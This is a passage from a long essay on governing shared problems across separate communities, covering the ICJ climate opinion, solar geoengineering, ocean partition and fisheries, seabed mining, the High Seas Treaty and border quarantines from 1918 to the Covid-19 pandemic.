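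The geographer Mike Hulme thinks it is a mistake to search for a single destination. In a chapter of Böhm and Sullivan's *Negotiating Climate Change in Crisis* (2021), he describes four groups that accept the same science but want incompatible futures. Eco-modernists want more technology, the Chinese Communist Party wants an "ecological civilisation", Extinction Rebellion wants to overturn capitalism, and Pope Francis called for an inner conversion. Hulme concludes that a target such as 2°C is an illusion. He prefers many smaller projects at several scales, and a politics in which people who lose an argument have at least been heard.

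Hulme is right that temperature measurements cannot settle whether to aim for 1.5°C or 2°C, and Antalya's 46 small agreements and one large failure fit his account rather well. People holding each of his four outlooks might also agree to close the same coal plant for different reasons. But the projects still have to add up to enough, which is the difficulty Chakrabarty found in having one planet and no single "we". Hulme offers no way to tell whether there are too few projects except the global numbers he distrusts.

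### The court's opinion

Young people from the Pacific campaigned for a legal answer on what states owe one another on climate, and the government of Vanuatu took up their cause. The UN General Assembly then put the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, which replied unanimously on 23 July 2025. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the opinion limits each country's discretion over its pledge under the Paris Agreement. The pledge must show the highest ambition possible, and all the pledges together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal.

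The judges also found that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states, requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate whether or not they have joined a climate treaty. The United States therefore could not end this duty by leaving the Paris Agreement. A state that fails to protect the climate, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act and might have to pay compensation.

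Nozick's followers and their critics disagree about whether someone who burns coal is harming the neighbours or only declining to help them. The judges treated it as a harm. They also found that an individual state can be responsible for damage that many states cause together. Nozick worried that small harms from many sources would escape the courts, and the opinion removes, in principle, one of the obstacles to addressing them there.

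The advisory opinion has little force in practice. It is not binding, and the judges did not name any country as responsible. They made the standard for each pledge depend partly on a country's past emissions and level of development but gave no figures, so when the pledges together fall short, every government can still argue that another country should increase its pledge.

The General Assembly endorsed the opinion on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, according to IISD's *UN initiates follow-up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026). The American government had earlier urged other countries to press Vanuatu to drop the resolution, according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN* (2026). The advocacy group Climate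 Rights International, in *UN* (2026), welcomed the vote but criticised what negotiators had removed. The Secretary-General may report on gaps in climate action only "without implying any determination of responsibility", and has no new money for the work.

UniGov's carbon rule needs somebody to declare that emissions across a border are a wrong, decide who has committed it, and make them stop. Fifteen judges have made the declaration in their opinion, but governments have so far kept the Secretary-General from deciding who is responsible, and nobody is in a position to make the emitters stop. The judges also found that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost one of its elements, such as its territory, so an island community could survive in law after the sea had covered its land. Neither Nozick nor Alexander considers what other communities would owe a community without any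 territory.

The court is less useful to worlds that are not states, because only states can bring cases before it. The judges said that whether individuals can hold a state responsible depends on other legal instruments. A river community in Colombia would have to rely on the Colombian government to sue another country, even if that government were also licensing the mine upstream.

### Changing everyone's sky

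It is hard to get countries to cut emissions enough, but a single country might do too much solar geoengineering. The best-known version would use aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, so that slightly less sunlight reached the ground. Volcanic eruptions have the same basic effect, and Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that an early programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year, which many governments could afford alone. The particles might change rainfall, would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and would need constant renewal. If people stopped abruptly after decades, the warming that the particles had masked would return within a few years.

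The economist Martin Weitzman called this a free-driver problem, because whoever wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone. Suppose three islands want cooling of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, and each island's loss is half the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. If the third island acts alone, everyone gets 1.5 degrees and the combined loss is 1.63. A ban on cooling would be better, with a loss of 1.25. A majority vote would be better still, because it would settle on 0.5 degrees, the middle island's choice, with a loss of 0.63, close to the lowest possible 0.58.

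UniGov could police stratospheric cooling more easily than coal, since aircraft that spread particles for years are hard to hide. But banning all cooling would let the sea flood the low-lying island, while allowing some would mean setting the temperature for everybody. Nozick's framework gives UniGov little guidance, because the particles, which would sit in the stratosphere and slightly whiten the sky, resemble the high smoke that he admitted he could not forbid.

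An early dispute concerned a balloon test that Harvard researchers planned for June 2021 at a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The test was part of the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in which the researchers planned to release a small amount of mineral dust at an altitude of about 20 kilometres and study how it behaved. The June flight would only test the balloon's equipment, without releasing any dust. Kiruna is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Sámi people, many of whom herd reindeer and already contend with a rapidly warming Arctic.

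In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. They complained that the researchers had arranged the flight without talking to the Sámi people, the Swedish authorities or Swedish civil society. They also objected to the technology itself, saying that stopping it suddenly would be dangerous and that it might weaken efforts to end fossil fuel use. They wanted no such experiment in Sweden or anywhere else. At the end of March the committee recommended that the researchers postpone the flight until they had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

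The physical risk of flying an empty balloon was tiny, so there was almost no spillover in the economist's sense. Supporters of research argue that without tests governments may one day have to decide in ignorance. The Saami Council objected to an earlier step, in which a few scientists began developing something that would alter every community's sky and asked permission only from the owner of a launch site. Stengers's request that decisions slow down has seldom had such a clear effect. The delay did the climate little harm, because nobody could yet cool the planet. Delay would do more harm if the choice were between cooling and losing a country to the sea, though Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, warns against using a crisis as an excuse not to seek consent.

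Other groups have been less willing to wait. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico and began selling "cooling credits". The Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington researchers from spraying sea salt from a ship's deck, a test related to cloud brightening. Tennessee passed a law against releasing substances to change the weather or sunlight the same year, and Florida followed in 2025. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency instead put about £57 million into research in May 2025, including some small outdoor tests. In October 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American company that wants to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million from private investors.

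All of these bans depend on control of territory. Mexico can close its own launch sites, but a company can move to another country and the particles will drift back over Mexico. The Saami Council succeeded because a university that cared about its reputation needed to launch from Sápmi, but a government with its own airfields would not need anyone's permission.

In 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree on it. African environment ministers have called for an agreement not to use the technology at all. Such an agreement would suit a world of many worlds better than a carbon treaty does, since its members need not agree on an amount and most of them would give up nothing by signing. But restraint is a weakest-link good, because a single capable country that left the agreement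 could undo it for everyone, whereas a country that leaves a carbon treaty adds its own emissions to the total.

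## The oceans

Unlike the atmosphere, the sea can be divided, and governments have drawn borders across it. This is the largest partition anyone has attempted, and it is old enough for researchers to measure how well it works.

### How governments divided the water

For about three centuries a country controlled only a narrow belt along its coast, usually three nautical miles wide, and the rest of the sea was free to all. By the middle of the twentieth century, foreign fishing fleets and the threat of pollution had led coastal states to claim more of the sea, according to a history by the United Nations (1998). In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the metal-rich nodules on the deep seabed should belong to everybody, so that the countries with the best technology could not take them first.

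The United Nations (1982) adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and has never joined.

A coastal state governs its territorial sea, the first 12 nautical miles from the coast, much as it governs its land. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it, but lose that right if they fish, spy or pollute seriously. Out to 24 miles, the state may still enforce its customs, immigration and health laws. The exclusive economic zone stretches from the territorial sea to 200 miles. There the state has the rights to the fish, oil and minerals and decides how much others may take, but it does not own the water. Foreign ships may still sail through, and foreign companies may lay cables.

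The high seas lie beyond 200 miles from the coast, where no state may claim sovereignty and any state's boats may fish. A trawler there is governed almost entirely by the country whose flag it flies. Different rules apply to the seabed underneath, which the convention's drafters called the Area. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* declares the Area and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". No state or company may appropriate any of it, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf.

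The zones gave some small countries great bargaining power. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, eight Pacific island states whose waters are rich in skipjack tuna, jointly limit the number of days that foreign boats may fish and sell those days to the fleets. Their income from access rose from about $60 million in 2010 to roughly $500 million a year by the end of the decade. Their licences also bar boats from certain pockets of high seas between their zones, even though none of the states controls those waters. They can set these terms because the fleets want access to their tuna, whereas a low-lying island has little leverage over countries that burn coal.

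Giving a government control of its waters does not ensure that it manages the fish well, however. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found that the share of stocks fished beyond the sustainable limit rose from 10 per cent in the early 1970s to 30 per cent by the late 1990s, the period in which most countries claimed their 200-mile zones. In 2025 the FAO put the share at about 35 per cent.

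### Do countries overfish the stocks they share?

Fish are a common-pool resource, and many stocks span several countries' zones. Under the convention, countries that share a stock "shall seek" to agree on how to conserve it, but they are not required to reach an agreement.

A simple model shows what may happen if countries fail to cooperate. Suppose an unfished stock settles at a size of 1. At any smaller size x, it grows by x(1 − x) a year, which is greatest when x is a half. Each country chooses a fishing effort, e, and catches ex a year. Each extra unit of effort by any country eventually reduces the stock by one unit. When a country adds a little effort, its catch therefore rises by x per unit added, because more of its boats are fishing, and falls by e per unit, because its existing boats find fewer fish. It keeps adding effort until e equals x, ignoring the loss to other countries'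 boats.

If n countries all reason this way, their total effort is nx. The stock is steady when total effort is 1 − x, so it settles at 1/(n + 1) of its unfished level. A single owner keeps the stock at half that level, where it grows fastest. Ten countries reduce it to an eleventh and together catch only a third as much as the single owner would. The model exaggerates the depletion because it assumes that fishing costs nothing, while real crews stop fishing once fish become scarce.

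In *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries* (2007; final version in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, 2009), the economist Stephanie McWhinnie tested the prediction on fish stocks around the world. She used the FAO's ratings, which run from underexploited to depleted, for 208 combinations of species and ocean region. These stocks made up about half the value of the world's marine catch. The ratings used data up to 1994 and 2002, which gave 373 observations. For each stock, she counted the economic zones in which anyone caught it, from one to 28, and estimated how the chance of each rating changed with that number, controlling for the price of the fish, the climate, how fast the species reproduces, and the wealth and stability of the countries.

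| Countries sharing the stock | Model: stock left, compared with no fishing | Model: total catch, compared with one owner | McWhinnie: increase in chance of overfishing | McWhinnie: increase in chance of depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 33% | 89% | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 56% | 28% | 60% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% | 56% | 136% |

McWhinnie's increases in the chance of depletion are relative to a stock in one country's waters. Only 6 to 8 per cent of all the stocks were depleted, so even a doubled chance is fairly small.

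The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In 1994, depleted stocks were shared by about eight countries on average and moderately exploited stocks by about twelve, so the pattern appears only after adjusting for price, climate and other factors. The effect was half as large in a simpler statistical model. When McWhinnie compared each stock only with itself at the two dates, she could not distinguish the effect from zero, though few stocks can have gained or lost many countries in eight years. Economists who later examined almost 1,300 shared stocks also found more overexploitation and collapse where more countries fished, when they judged the stocks by their catches, an imperfect guide because catches also fall when people choose to fish less.

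Contrary to the theory, McWhinnie found that stocks also fished on the high seas, which nobody owns, were in better condition than other stocks. She suggests that distance from shore may protect them. This advantage seems to have shrunk between the two dates, perhaps because fleets moved farther out as coastal fish became scarce or governments restricted coastal fishing.

The boundaries of fishing zones also stay fixed when the fish move. Around 2007, mackerel in the north-east Atlantic began to spread into Icelandic waters in large numbers, and Iceland, which had caught almost none, started a big fishery. The European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands did not want to reduce their shares to make room for it. In most years since, the governments' combined quotas have exceeded what scientists advised, and in 2025 the scientists called for a cut of about 70 per cent. Each government could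 defend its quota as fair by pointing to the fish in its own zone.

### What drifts and what dissolves

Plastic waste is harder to assign to a country than fish, which can be counted against a quota. Henderson Island, an uninhabited British territory in the South Pacific, has a 200-mile zone around it, yet researchers who visited in 2015 estimated that 38 million pieces of plastic lay on its beaches. A coastal state can punish a ship that dumps rubbish in its waters, but most plastic reaches the sea from land, where another country's laws apply.

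Acidification is harder still to keep out. An island state that bans every foreign boat from its zone can still lose its reef because of carbon dioxide from power stations on land. Seawater absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit, which has made the surface of the ocean roughly 30 per cent more acidic since the industrial revolution. This makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells.

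A group of small island states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which the members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up, what the convention requires its members to do about climate change. In May 2024 the tribunal said that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution of the marine environment, so members must take all necessary measures to reduce them. The opinion is advisory and sets no emissions target for any country, and the same is true of the opinion the International Court of Justice gave a year later.

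### Who may mine the common heritage?

The Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, is responsible for the minerals under about 54 per cent of the world's ocean, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's briefing *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). A company that wants to explore needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract from the Authority. The Authority must also protect the marine environment and share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard to poorer countries. It acts as a single owner for something no community can own alone. It has no say over ships or fish, which makes its mandate narrow in the way the Substack essay on urgent coordination recommends.

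The International Seabed Authority's rules favour miners. A 1994 agreement changed the original scheme to win over industrial countries that disliked it. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the plan is approved unless two-thirds of the 36-member council vote against it, including a majority in each of the council's blocs. But no company has yet been able to mine commercially under a contract, because members have argued for years over the mining rules and still had not adopted them in late 2026.

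The United States has gone ahead without them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law that Congress meant as a stopgap while the convention was being negotiated. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration began to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. The firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of that area.

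Conservation groups sued in September 2026 because NOAA had released none of the material the public needed to assess the application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

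American officials hold that a country outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea keeps its old freedom to mine the deep seabed. Opponents reply that so many states have accepted the seabed as common heritage that the principle now binds every country as customary law. As in Kukathas's Federation, no court has authority over both sides to settle the dispute. A miner needs permission from only one government, so one country can undo the restraint of all the others. But members of the International Seabed Authority must not recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules, and miners still have to land, smelt and sell the ore. The Metals Company has tested its processing at a smelter in Japan, which is a member. If members refused the metal, this would work somewhat like Nordhaus's tariff, but on one product.

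The islands nearest to the mining are divided. Nauru and Tonga sponsored exploration because they hoped to earn from it, while Palau, Fiji and Samoa have called for a moratorium. In the American territories, residents have little say. Guam's governor signed a ban on seabed mining in June 2026, but it applies only within three miles of shore. Beyond that the federal government decides, and it has proposed leasing seabed near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands despite more than 60,000 objections. These territories face UniGov's problem on a small scale, since the central government has an army and their residents cannot vote for president.

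The people included in "mankind" also disagree about what the seabed is. Solomon Kahoʻohalahala, a Native Hawaiian elder, has told delegates at the Authority about the Kumulipo, a creation chant in which life begins in the deep ocean. For him the seabed is where his ancestors come from, and a fair share of the profits would not compensate for digging it up. De la Cadena and Blaser would recognise this objection, since sharing benefits equally assumes that everyone sees the nodules as a benefit. The convention requires the Authority to consider the interests of peoples who have not yet gained self-government, but not to obtain their consent. NOAA rejected comments that its new rule conflicted with Indigenous values.

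### A treaty for the high seas

The High Seas Treaty, the first general treaty to protect wildlife on the high seas, came into force on 17 January 2026. It had 100 parties by 23 September (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026) and 104 by late October. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

Parties to the treaty may now create protected areas on the high seas, must assess the environmental effects of new activities there, and must share the benefits of any medicines or other products from deep-sea organisms. If they can't reach consensus on a protected area, they may adopt it by a three-quarters vote, so one government can't block it as Saudi Arabia and others can block a climate text. But a party that objects can opt out on limited grounds, and the treaty doesn't bind countries outside it.

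The treaty leaves existing bodies in place. The National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) notes that regional fisheries organisations still set catch quotas and the Seabed Authority still controls mining. Parties may therefore declare a reserve while the countries in a fisheries body go on fishing in it, unless enough of them belong to both and vote the same way. The reserves are also some way off. About 1 per cent of the high seas has protection now, against a goal of 30 per cent by 2030. The parties cannot approve a new area before their second conference, and nobody has decided who will patrol one, according to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*

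The first conference of the parties to the BBNJ Agreement, the high seas treaty, meets in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. Only parties can vote, and 22 of the 104 are African, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*. If six more African countries joined, Africa would have more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs three-quarters. They have until 12 December 2026 to join in time.

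This treaty gives Indigenous peoples a larger role than the 1982 convention does. Parties must aim to ensure that nobody uses traditional knowledge about marine organisms without the free, prior and informed consent of the people who hold it. Those who propose a protected area must draw on such knowledge where it is available and consult Indigenous peoples, and the treaty's scientific body is meant to include experts in traditional knowledge. The consent requirement does not extend to activities at sea, so a Pacific community can refuse to share its knowledge of a seamount but has no vote on whether anyone may trawl it.

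### A sea of islands

All these zones are measured outwards from the land, which treats the water as a gap between islands. Epeli Hau'ofa, a Tongan anthropologist who taught in Fiji, thought this was a mistake that Europeans had brought with them. His essay *Our Sea of Islands* (Hau'ofa 1994, first published in 1993) contrasts "islands in a far sea" with "a sea of islands". In the first view, the Pacific countries are specks, too small and remote to support themselves, while in the second, people live in the whole ocean. People on Tonga's main island used to call those from the other islands *kakai mei tahi*, people from the sea.

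Before colonial powers drew borders, Fijians, Samoans, Tongans and others sailed between islands to trade, marry, visit relatives and fight. Hau'ofa describes the boundaries of that time as "points of entry that were constantly negotiated and even contested". Colonial borders then confined people to what looked like tiny countries. Hau'ofa had taught his students that these countries were hopelessly dependent on aid, but he changed his mind after seeing their dismay.

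Hau'ofa uses modern economic zones to show that Pacific countries are not small. If its zone is counted, Kiribati is among the largest countries in the world. The tuna states have also made good use of these zones. But Hau'ofa objects to treating their boundaries as the limits of people's lives.

Some Pacific leaders now want the law to reflect this older view. In March 2024 the Māori king, Tūheitia, and traditional leaders from the Cook Islands signed *He Whakaputanga Moana*, a declaration that recognises whales as legal persons with rights such as free movement and a healthy sea. New Zealand had already made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Legal personhood suits migrating animals because a person keeps the same rights across borders, whereas a tuna comes under a new owner's rules each time it crosses one.

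The declaration does not bind any government, so a whale's rights would still depend on whose waters it was in. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and hunts whales in its own waters. Personhood is also less useful for managing fish. Hau'ofa's Pacific Islanders have always fished, and people who eat from the sea need to know how many fish they may take.

His essay does change what an archipelago is. The United Nations' *Part IV Archipelagic States* defines an archipelago to include its "interconnecting waters". A country such as Indonesia or Fiji may draw its baseline around its outermost islands and govern the sea inside, but it must respect its immediate neighbours' traditional fishing rights there. In Nozick's and Alexander's designs, the islands have charters and the space between them is only a route for people who want to leave. Alexander's story doesn't require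 anyone to agree on who may fish the water between islands.

In archipelago designs, people also belong to one community at a time. Hau'ofa ends his essay with a Tongan friend who lives in Berkeley, California, and trims hedges and lays driveways. Every few months the friend flies to Fiji to buy kava, a root made into a drink. He takes T-shirts to students there and to his relatives in Tonga, and brings seafood home to help put two sons through college. An archipelago would have to decide which island he had left and which could tax him.

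## Pathogens

People carry influenza and Covid-19 across the sea, so a community can keep these viruses out by stopping travelers at its ports and roads, whereas no island can keep out carbon dioxide. The method does not work against diseases that birds or mosquitoes carry. It has seldom worked for long, though in one case it protected an entire territory.

### The two Samoas in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed between 50 and 100 million people. Two foreign powers ruled the Samoan islands at the time, under a division agreed in 1899 without consulting the Samoans. The US Navy ran the small eastern part, American Samoa, and New Zealand ran the larger western part, which its troops had taken from Germany in 1914. The two parts are about 50 kilometres apart, and Samoans sailed between them for births, funerals and the rituals of chieftaincy.

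On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune*, on its monthly run through the region, brought influenza to Apia, the capital of Western Samoa. According to an official report reproduced on the forum FluTrackers, 7,542 of 30,738 people had died by the end of the year. NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, gives a later estimate of 8,500 deaths, or 22 per cent of the population. American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, had no influenza deaths.

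*Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) traces the difference to how the two powers governed. The American commandant, John Poyer, had the same authority over Samoans as over his own men. The US Constitution did not apply to Samoans, and the Navy Department had stopped reviewing the commandants' regulations in 1902. Poyer had no orders from Washington about influenza, but he followed the newspapers and radio briefings, and at the end of October he quarantined all traffic from outside. On 3 November a steamer arrived from San Francisco after fourteen people had fallen ill on the voyage and one had died. Poyer isolated the two who were still sick, quarantined the passengers bound for Western Samoa and let nobody else ashore. Later that month the western administrator sent a boat with mail. Poyer met it outside the harbour and told its master that the crew and the mail would have to spend five days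 in quarantine, so the boat went home without delivering the mail.

Poyer could guard one harbour, but he had too few Americans to patrol the rest of the coast, where Samoan sailors could land on any beach. The Navy had left the district chiefs' authority largely in place, and the chiefs organised Samoans to patrol the waters and direct every boat to the quarantine station. McLane doubts that non-Samoans could have stopped Samoan sailors from making the crossing.

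Robert Logan, the New Zealand administrator of Western Samoa, had the power to close the port. He did not quarantine the *Talune*, and he let it carry the infection on to Tonga (RNZ, 2018). Three doctors and almost thirty trained assistants in American Samoa offered to come and help, but his administration never accepted. A Royal Commission later found administrative neglect and poor judgement, according to NZHistory.

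Neither eastern nor western Samoans had a vote on whether their port stayed open. Those in the east were lucky to have the ruler they did, but his rules treated them worse than white residents, who could quarantine at home while Samoans had to do so in hospital.

### What a quarantine needs

McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, compared eleven territories. They called a quarantine strict if officials monitored everybody on board, healthy or not, for at least a day before anyone could land. Eight of the territories show the pattern:

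| Territory | Border rule | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia on departing ships | under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Passengers without symptoms could land | 52 |
| Tahiti | Passengers without symptoms could land | 190 |
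| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

New Zealand had no systematic border control and still lost far fewer people than Western Samoa, so border control explains only part of the difference. Western Samoa ran short of food and medical help, and its people may have had less immunity. Still, all four strict quarantines delayed the virus. It killed fewer people when it arrived, possibly because it had become milder, though McLeod and colleagues have little data to confirm this.

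The half-measures in Fiji and Tahiti failed because people can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill. The health officer at Cape Nome, Alaska, made the same mistake when he ended a quarantine early because he saw no symptoms among a steamship's passengers. A large outbreak followed, according to *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*. Other governments acted too late, after the virus had arrived. *Back to the Future* reports that Britain and South Africa dismissed maritime quarantine as impractical.

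The amount of traffic matters as much as the rules. American Samoa received about sixty ships a year from overseas. If each arrival had a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing the virus past quarantine, a place receiving sixty ships a year would have a 94 per cent chance of staying free of it that year. With ten flights a day, the chance would be less than 3 per cent. A place with little trade loses little income by cutting traffic, and few traders in American Samoa stood to lose from a closed port.

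By 2009 airlines served every Pacific island territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* judged timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. In 2020 many did quarantine in time, by stopping flights. Samoa prevented Covid-19 from spreading until March 2022, by which time most adults had been vaccinated. About thirty of its roughly 200,000 people died of the disease.

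Closing a border suspends the right to leave, which is the main safeguard in an archipelago. UniGov's capital has to admit everyone, so an epidemic would probably reach it early and spread outwards with the teachers and embassy staff. If UniGov stopped its free flights, a girl who wanted to escape her parents' island would have to wait until the epidemic was over.

*Mobility restrictions for the control of epidemics* models a riskier and a safer community and finds that closing the border between them sometimes raises the total number of infections. This could happen if people confined to the riskier community infect more people there than they would have infected elsewhere.

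### Closures in 2020

Two Indigenous governments closed their territories on 16 March 2020. In Mexico, the EZLN (2020), the Zapatistas' army, declared a red alert and advised its civilian councils to shut the *caracoles*, the movement's centres for self-government and receiving visitors. It complained that the Mexican government had no coherent plan. In central Australia, the board that runs the Anangu Pitjantjatjara Yankunytjatjara (APY) Lands stopped issuing new entry permits ten days before the federal government restricted access to remote communities, according to *Regulating Movement in Pandemic Times*.

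The Zapatistas took advice from scientists and told their communities to wear masks, stay away from cities and quarantine anyone who had been near an infected person for fifteen days. They gave neighbours who support the political parties the same advice. In the EZLN's *Part Six* (2020), published that October, the command reported twelve deaths that might have been Covid-19. It counted them all because the communities had no tests, and wrote, "These 12 deaths are our responsibility." Twelve deaths in six months is a small number for a movement with many thousands of members, but without tests or an outside count nobody can say how much of that is due to the closure.

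Results were less encouraging in the Peruvian Amazon, where Abizaid, Takasaki and Coomes (2024), in *COVID-19 and protection measures adopted in rural amazon communities*, telephoned the leaders of 469 communities in July 2020. About 60 per cent of the communities had widely adopted limits on entry, but leaders in 91.5 per cent reported at least one confirmed or suspected case. Remoteness delayed the virus but did not keep it out, partly because people travelled to the city to collect cash payments from the state's relief programme. Deaths possibly due to the virus amounted to at most 0.07 per cent of the rural population, compared with 0.27 per cent in the cities. The survey cannot show how much the closures contributed to the lower rural death rate, because by August some communities seem to have been keeping their distance in response to the virus having already arrived.

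In *Metapopulation dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in a small-scale Amazonian society* (2023), Kraft, Seabright and colleagues simulated an epidemic among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm and forage in scattered villages. They used two decades of data on how often people visited town and one another. In the model, about 80 per cent of the 7,269 adults caught the virus within 150 days, and villages far from any market town did no better than those nearby. One traveller could start an outbreak, and visits between villages spread it. Blood tests from 612 people after the first wave broadly confirmed the predictions. Kraft and colleagues also modelled voluntary isolation and found it unlikely to work without "implausibly high levels of centralized control".

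American Samoa had some control over travel in 1918 because a naval officer's orders and the chiefs' authority supported each other. Among the Tsimane, no one can forbid a cousin's visit. That freedom, which admirers of small communities usually praise, left their villages exposed during an epidemic.

Governments with the power to close a place don't always use it considerately. At Yarrabah, an Aboriginal community in Queensland, leaders had agreed to close the road after giving residents three days to stock up. *Leading with local solutions to keep Yarrabah safe* reports that someone at a meeting about the plan got a text saying police were already setting up a checkpoint on a federal order. Police and soldiers staffed it for almost three months. A local health service staff member said that Yarrabah saw no cases, but a community leader remembered that people "didn't have any money that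 week".

### Barriers that somebody else must guard

Some peoples in the Amazon avoid lasting contact with everyone else. They have separated themselves more than any of Alexander's colonists, and they have little immunity to common infections. But they cannot close their borders, because the gold miners, loggers and land-grabbers who enter their forests are often armed.

In mid-2020 the Articulation of Indigenous Peoples of Brazil (APIB), a national organisation, and six political parties brought a case, ADPF 709, against the federal government in Brazil's Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal). According to the court's order of 1 July, *Medida Cautelar na Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 709*, they asked for sanitary barriers around some thirty named territories where isolated or recently contacted peoples live. They also asked the state to remove invaders from seven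 Indigenous lands, using the armed forces if necessary. Their other requests were a "situation room" with Indigenous members to manage the pandemic response, and health care for all Indigenous people, including those in cities.

On 8 July Justice Luís Roberto Barroso ordered the barriers and gave the government ten days to present a plan (APIB, *O que é uma ADPF?*). He did not order the invaders' immediate removal. He thought all the requests were relevant, but wrote that not all could be met by a simple act of will, with "pen and ink" (Supremo Tribunal Federal). In August nine of the eleven justices upheld his order in full, and the other two did not take part (Instituto Socioambiental, *STF confirma liminar obrigando governo Bolsonaro a combater Covid-19 entre povos indígenas*, 2020).

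At the situation room's first meeting, held online, poor sound and picture kept Indigenous delegates from following the discussion, and they said that some officials had insulted them. Barroso told the government to use a platform that worked. He also ruled that the army had to take part, because nobody else could build the barriers, carry health teams up the rivers and hold back invasions. He called this a fact of reality and denied that he was legitimising militarisation (Supremo Tribunal Federal). By June 2021 he was criticising the federal government for a lack of transparency and delaying tactics (Barroso, 2021).

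The case is strong evidence that a community that asks only to be left alone can still need an outside enforcer to make its neighbours comply. In Kukathas's Federation of Liberty, the isolated peoples would be free to defend themselves, but nobody would have a duty to help them, and a few hundred people cannot hold off thousands of miners. Nozick's framework does better because its central authority's first task is to stop invasions.

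But the enforcer in Brazil was the government, which the plaintiffs accused of letting the invaders in, and its own staff could infect villagers. The plaintiffs complained in their petition that health teams visited villages without quarantining first. Soldiers who guard a forest pose a similar risk because they have to live near it. An enforcer can sometimes avoid these dangers by acting at the point of departure, as Australia did for New Caledonia in 1918 by holding ships in its own ports. Brazil could similarly control the towns, airstrips and fuel suppliers that miners depend on, without sending many people into the forest.

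Nobody could ask the isolated peoples what they wanted without ending their isolation. APIB, whose members deal with the state all the time, spoke for them. Barroso described the proceedings as a dialogue between "our culture" and Indigenous traditions, and Blaser and de la Cadena likewise expect worlds to negotiate. When a people refuses to meet anyone, others have to infer its consent from its continued absence.

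### The last case of smallpox

Closing a border can delay an outbreak, but a community usually depends on others to make use of the extra time. Even Poyer relied on foreign newspapers to learn that a dangerous influenza was coming. Under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event could become an international emergency, but they may suffer for doing so. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 and quickly published its genetic sequence. Dozens of countries responded by stopping flights from the region, although the variant was already in Europe. Such responses give governments a reason to report the next variant more slowly.

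Distant outbreaks also concern everyone, because each infection gives the virus another chance to produce a new variant. Communities depend on one another for vaccines too. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, meaning that one success can serve everyone, but each dose mainly protects the person who gets it. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

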